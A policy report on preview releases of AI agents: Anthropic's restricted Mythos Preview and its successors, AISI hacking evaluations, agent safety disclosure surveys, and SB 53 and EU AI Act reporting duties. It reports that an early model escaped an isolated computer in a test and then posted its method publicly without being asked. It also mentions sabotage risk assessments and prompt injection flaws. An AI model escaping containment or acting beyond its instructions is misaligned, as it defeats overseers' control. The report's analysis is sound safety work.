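Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers can use the same skill to break into programs that defenders use to repair them, and Anthropic concluded that broad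 access could speed up attacks.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card assesses four risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and automated research. It covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI's framework does track, in a separate section.

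Anthropic therefore made its most cautious release decision outside the policy meant to govern severe risks. Version 3.1 of that policy, in force since April 2, clarified that Anthropic could take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. But because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could also choose to lift it. Although Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before offering models of this class widely, it did not specify how well those safeguards had to perform.

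### How the documents describe the release

Anthropic described the model's release status in different ways. The launch post called the model "unreleased" and the programme a research preview. A footnote in the system card also says that the model "has not been released", but elsewhere the card describes Anthropic's decision to release it to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model most precisely, as a "limited-release research preview" that was not available for general access.

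The wording matters because Anthropic's policy, as summarised in the card, requires the company to analyse a "significantly more capable" model when it *releases* it. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met that standard and published the analysis, in practice treating the preview as a limited deployment that needed full documentation. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

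Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less sure than for any earlier model that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold for automated research. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model yet by Anthropic's measures, but people give more capable models harder tasks and watch them less closely, so their rare failures can do more damage.

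Some of those failures were serious. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. All the severe incidents Anthropic saw involved early versions, but the company had shared those versions with some outside pilot users.

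The documents were public on the day of the announcement, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had held before internal use. The delay was probably less of a problem for the partners than the missing deep research card had been for OpenAI's subscribers, because Anthropic could brief about 50 organisations directly. The wider public had no way of knowing that such a capable model was already in use.

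The limited release also made the risk assessment narrower. The *Alignment Risk Update* examined six ways the model might cause harm through its work inside Anthropic, such as sabotaging safety research or inserting hidden flaws in code. It left out risks from outside use because so few customers had access. But one of those customers was Google, which develops its own frontier models. When Anthropic released a successor to the public in June, it added to its assessment the risk of a model undermining research at other large AI developers. The cybersecurity-only terms made this less likely in April, but a model that searches a company's code for flaws could still do harm there. Anthropic could have explained why it considered the risk negligible.

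### The simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

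AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, this failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

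In May, AISI published results for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because no model had completed that simulation before.

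These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but they don't show how much damage a general release would have caused.

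The two versions also confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some benchmark results came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The Glasswing partners had the stronger April version. AISI's first published results therefore probably understated what the partners could do, and readers could not tell from the name "Mythos Preview" which version a test had measured.

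### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project if they met its entry requirements. A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards.

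| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 7 | June 9 | June 9 |
| Label | Research preview | None | None |
| Access | Selected organisations | General | Selected organisations |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Monitoring without blocking | Classifiers that pass requests to an older model | Relevant safeguards lifted |
| System card | Own card | Shared new card | Shared new card |

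For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers that detect four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Because of this fallback, Anthropic reported, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 performs modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also kept all traffic for 30 days. Forrester lists approved biology researchers and the US government among those with access to Mythos 5.

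Anthropic published a new system card and did a new assessment under its policy. Public access also led it to test its safeguards, which it had hardly needed to do for cybersecurity during the restricted preview in April, when it blocked nothing in that area. AISI, paid bug hunters and Anthropic's own staff tried to get past the new cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic concluded that doing so was extremely difficult but not impossible.

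In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for novel biological weapons, which concerned "significant help" to capable groups. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. It revised the wording on May 26, two weeks before the June release. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold either, but said this judgement was much less clear than the earlier one and that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

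Anthropic had announced the revision in advance and given a reason, so it does not look like a last-minute excuse. But under a literal reading of the old wording, Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold. If a developer can redefine a threshold shortly before a release, outsiders need the detailed results as well as the developer's conclusion.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a third-party archive page, states that access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5 and revised its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On September 1, Anthropic released version 5.1 in the same two forms, again with a new system card.

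### Objections to the restricted release

Some journalists doubted Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) described Mythos as "supposedly" too good to release and left open whether the claim was true. A company benefits when people believe its product is dangerously powerful. AISI's results are the best answer to these doubts because they come from a government body's own tests, but they had not been published when Anthropic announced the model.

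The speed of the change invites the opposite criticism. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic can answer that it followed its plan, since it had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class at scale once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 also did not give the public the cyber skills that had caused the concern. That answer depends on how well the classifiers work. Anthropic had not said in April how well they would need to work, so outsiders could not check whether it had waited long enough.

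The restricted release also raises a question of fairness, because large companies received a powerful defensive tool while small hospitals and software firms had to wait. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers of open-source software apply for access. More importantly, repairing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is more information about results than OpenAI gave for the Operator preview, but it covers the programme's benefits and does not show how often anyone tried to misuse the model.

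The restriction could only give defenders a temporary head start. By May, GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones. Even a few months are useful, though, if defenders use them to repair the software that attackers would target.

### Two meanings of "preview"

Cowork's "research preview" label was a warning to users that the product might not work properly. The danger with Mythos Preview came from its capabilities, and the people most at risk were those whose systems an attacker might target. Better performance is a reason to end a preview like Cowork's, but it increases the danger with a model like Mythos Preview, so the developer needs stronger safeguards or a reason to trust the users.

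The documentation differed just as much. Cowork relied on an existing model's card, whereas Anthropic documented Mythos Preview, a new model, at length for about 50 organisations. Both had the same label, so a customer could not have predicted this difference from it.

Anthropic also removed the "preview" label but kept access restricted. Existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described as "no longer in preview" but still available only to select partners. On October 6, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, covering Mythos 5.1 and its other leading models. It moved the Glasswing partners to a level called "Specialized Access", a name that, unlike "preview", indicates that access is restricted.

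## Outside checks on preview agents: surveys and disclosure laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish more about their agents than most developers do, so their releases are not typical of the industry. Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index, which covers more of the industry. Its 2024 edition included Anthropic's computer use beta, and its 2025 edition examines fewer agents in more detail.

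### What the 2025 Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on the world outside the chat and handle varied tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, and it had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and not confined to one field. The index describes 13 business platforms for building agents, 12 chat products and 5 browser agents as they stood on December 31, 2025.

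The researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent, including its price, guardrails and any outside testing. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents themselves. A blank therefore means that they found nothing published, and the developer may still have tested the agent. Companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

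Of the 240 safety items, 135 were blank. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. The share of safety items left blank was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

Only four agents had what the researchers counted as an agent-specific system card: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these were also the only ones among the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent's behaviour.

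The count of four may be too high. In a case study in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code cites the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not listed under its own name among the AI Agent Index's 30 agents, so the researchers presumably counted it as part of another Google product. Three cards qualify if a card must cover the agent and not just its model, including OpenAI's addendum for Codex. A card can also leave out a lot, as Google's card for Computer Use did on prompt injection.

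The 25 agents without published results may still run on tested models, because the researchers deliberately excluded tests of the underlying model alone. Most of the indexed agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. Those cards cover weapons risks better than they cover a particular product's resistance to malicious web pages.

The researchers found that Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carries out a task without stopping for approval once the user has started it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but they found no safety results for Comet itself and no outside testing. Security researchers discovered several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025.

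In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, project leader Leon Staufer accused developers of "a weaker form of safety washing" because they publish broad safety frameworks but little evidence. The Index supports the complaint about evidence, since developers had published internal safety results for only five of the 30 agents. They had published benchmark scores for only nine, so the contrast with capability results is less stark. For most of the agents, developers had published neither.

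### Comparison with the 2024 edition

The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 systems and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Further Details* reports that limited information was available about developers' safety policies and their internal and external testing.

Readers cannot tell from the two editions whether disclosure improved, because the researchers changed the selection rules and kept only nine of the old items unchanged. The 2024 edition also included agents from university groups, which were more willing to answer questions. The newer list favours large, well-known developers, which can best afford to test and document their products, so its blanks are more troubling than the same number would have been in 2024.

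### Why the Index cannot isolate the effect of a label

None of the 45 items records whether an agent was a preview, a beta or a finished product, so the Index cannot show whether previews have worse documentation. The researchers also excluded "limited pre-releases", which removes many of the releases where this question matters most. They considered Project Mariner, Jules, Amazon's Nova Act and Microsoft's Magentic-UI, but included none of them in the 30. The paper does not explain each exclusion.

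The entry for Claude Code lists both its initial release in February 2025 and its general release in May. But it describes the safety documents available at the end of 2025, so it doesn't show what users could read on either date.

The 2024 edition of the MIT AI Agent Index treated a beta as a deployment. It accepted only agents that were commercially deployed or open source, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. Its entry for Anthropic's computer use gives October 22, 2024, the first day of the public beta, as the deployment date.

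Of the four agents credited with cards, Claude Code and Codex began as research previews, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was still in public preview at the end of 2025. Only ChatGPT agent launched without a provisional label. An agent can therefore have both a preview label and a card, but these four cases don't show how many previews had no card. To find out, researchers would need the label, the launch date and the date of the first safety document for all 95 candidates. Most of that information should be public.

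### Previews from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Amazon released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, as a research preview for developers in spring 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that anyone in the United States with an Amazon account could use it. Amazon's launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova Act*, includes benchmark scores for reading and clicking on web pages. Nova Act beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on two of three tests that Amazon ran itself. The post contains no safety results and does not mention an assessment under a safety framework. In it, Amazon told developers that they did not need to watch each action once an agent worked, and gave the example of an agent that orders a salad every Tuesday. Amazon was already using Nova Act in Alexa+, its voice assistant.

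By then, Amazon had a *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, in which it promises to evaluate new frontier models before deployment and to publish information about the evaluation "in connection with the launch". Amazon did not say in the launch post whether it considered Nova Act a frontier model, so the missing results do not prove that it broke the promise.

In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nova 2.0 Lite, a general-purpose model, stayed below Amazon's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In a study with nearly 800 participants, the model did improve the technical parts of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon added filters and monitoring in response. The Amazon team called the results "also indicative" for Nova Act, because by then a custom version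 of Nova 2.0 Lite powered it.

This information was useful, but it appeared about ten months after the preview opened and does not show what Amazon had tested by the opening. Krishna and colleagues wrote that Amazon would publish safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available. If Amazon keeps to that timing, it could test a model before its preview and publish the results only when the preview ends, much as Google planned to do with its full report on Gemini 2.5.

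In its service card for the finished Nova Act service, AWS warns that some of the content does not apply to the developer tools on the website where Amazon had offered the preview.

Microsoft introduced computer use in Copilot Studio, its platform for building business agents, as an early-access research preview in April 2025. The feature ran on Computer-Using Agent, the model behind OpenAI's Operator, and OpenAI had already reported on that model's severe risks. Microsoft had published its own safety framework two months earlier but does not appear to have reported assessing the preview under it. Most of the new risks came from what Microsoft's customers connected to the agent, which OpenAI's tests could not have covered.

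xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 3 model as a beta in February 2025, together with a search agent called DeepSearch. It does not appear to have published a model card or framework results at launch. Its framework was then a draft, which applied only to future models that were not yet in development. Grok 4 followed in July without a beta label, and xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for it. The label is therefore a poor explanation for xAI's missing documents.

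### When California requires a report

Under voluntary commitments, developers decided which releases to report on and when. California changed this for the largest models with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency and is much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

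The law covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

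Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not mention price, number of users or product label. The only exception is for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

### Whether a paid preview fits the exception

A developer could argue that a research preview exists to evaluate a model. OpenAI released Operator to a limited group partly to monitor its use and improve the safeguards, and Anthropic wanted to learn from Claude Code how programmers use its models. If the exception depends on the developer's purpose, it might apply when the developer mainly wants to learn, even if users only want the agent to do tasks such as ordering groceries.

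The argument is weak for a product on general sale. Subscribers use it for their own work, and the developer earns money from them. Developers also learn from finished products, so if learning from customers were enough, almost any release could escape the reporting duty. The word "primary" seems intended to prevent this. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, which include giving the public timely information, and that supports a narrow exception.

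The developer faces another difficulty because the exception concerns evaluating the *model*, while developers often use previews to improve a product, for instance by finding out which tasks people give it or whether they understand its confirmation requests.

The exception fits outside testers much better. When a government institute examines a model before launch, or a company hires experts to attack it, evaluation is clearly the main purpose. A free trial for a few invited companies is harder to classify. It would probably depend on what the companies agreed to do, such as follow a test plan and report back, and on whether they also used the model in their ordinary business.

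The table applies this reading to earlier cases, assuming that the law had been in force in 2025 and that each model exceeds the computing threshold. Developers do not always disclose whether a model exceeds it.

| Release | Main use by outsiders | Model | Report due when access began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a government institute | Evaluating the model | New | No |
| Operator, 2025 | Customers' errands | GPT-4o with further training | Only if "substantially modified" |
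| Deep research, 2025 | Customers' research | Early o3, unreleased | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, 2025 | Users' own tasks | New | Yes |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Customers' files | Already released | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partners' security work | New | Yes, unless early access was mainly evaluation |

On this reading, OpenAI could not have waited 23 days to publish the deep research card, and Google could not have waited 22 days to publish the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Limiting access to a $200 subscription or labeling the model "experimental" would not have exempted them.

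SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the system card the same day, but many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The exception covers that use if the partners were mainly testing the model for Anthropic, but if they were mainly searching their own software for flaws, the report was arguably due when they first got access. It is not clear from the public documents which they were mainly doing.

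Like the frameworks, SB 53 can allow a developer to release a major new agent without a new safety document. Anthropic released Cowork 11 days after the law took effect, but on models it had already offered to the public. Access to a user's files changes the product, but it is doubtful that it makes the model a "substantially modified version". SB 53 leaves that judgement largely to developers, who must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report.

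### What SB 53 can enforce

Under California law, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required report, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or breaks its own framework. So if a developer promises in its framework to assess a model before any external deployment, it can be penalized for releasing a preview without that assessment. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

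The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. That is a small sum for these companies, though an official finding that a company had misled the public could harm it far more by damaging its reputation.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's but still far above harms such as a stolen loan estimate or an unwanted purchase of eggs. A company could comply fully without publishing a prompt injection rate.

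As of early October 2026, California does not appear to have announced a penalty over a preview, and no court seems to have interpreted the exception. The reading above follows from the wording of the law, and a judge could define evaluation more broadly.

### Placing a preview on the European market

Under the European Union's AI Act, "placing on the market" triggers the duties for general-purpose models. The term means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A research preview sold to European subscribers easily fits this definition, and so does a free experimental model from a company that hopes to sell it later.

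Because only the first supply counts, the duties begin with the preview. A developer that waits until general availability to complete its paperwork would be late.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion ends once customers have the model and does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the European Commission's general guide to product rules accepts that a manufacturer can hand over pre-production units for testing without placing them on the market. A developer might claim the same for an unfinished model that it shares privately with a few testers, but the guide was written for physical products, and the comparison is untested.

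Where an agent is released affects its developer's legal duties more clearly than a preview label does. OpenAI kept Operator out of the EU for the first seven weeks of its preview. If the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied then, the relevant date would have been the European launch, not the American one. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

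### What Europe requires developers to document

European law gives regulators more information than it gives users. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The public summary does not have to include safety results.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show compliance. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to complete a standard documentation form by the time they place a model on the market. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on severe risks and safeguards by the same deadline, but only for the most powerful models. The AI Office can accept this report up to 15 working days late if the company supplies an interim report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft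 and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

An early user may see none of this, because the safety chapter has companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Google could have given the AI Office a complete report on an experimental model without publishing a model card. In California, the same model would have needed a public report on the first day it was available.

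The European code may suit agents better in one respect, because it lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require a company to update its safety report. The update is required if the change undermines the company's earlier reasons for considering the risks acceptable, so adding a browser or command line to an unchanged model could trigger one. The code still concerns severe risks, so an ordinary office agent might not trigger an update, and the company makes the initial judgement.

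The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It does not appear to have announced a decision about a preview, so there is no official answer yet on how small or experimental a release must be to avoid counting as placed on the market.
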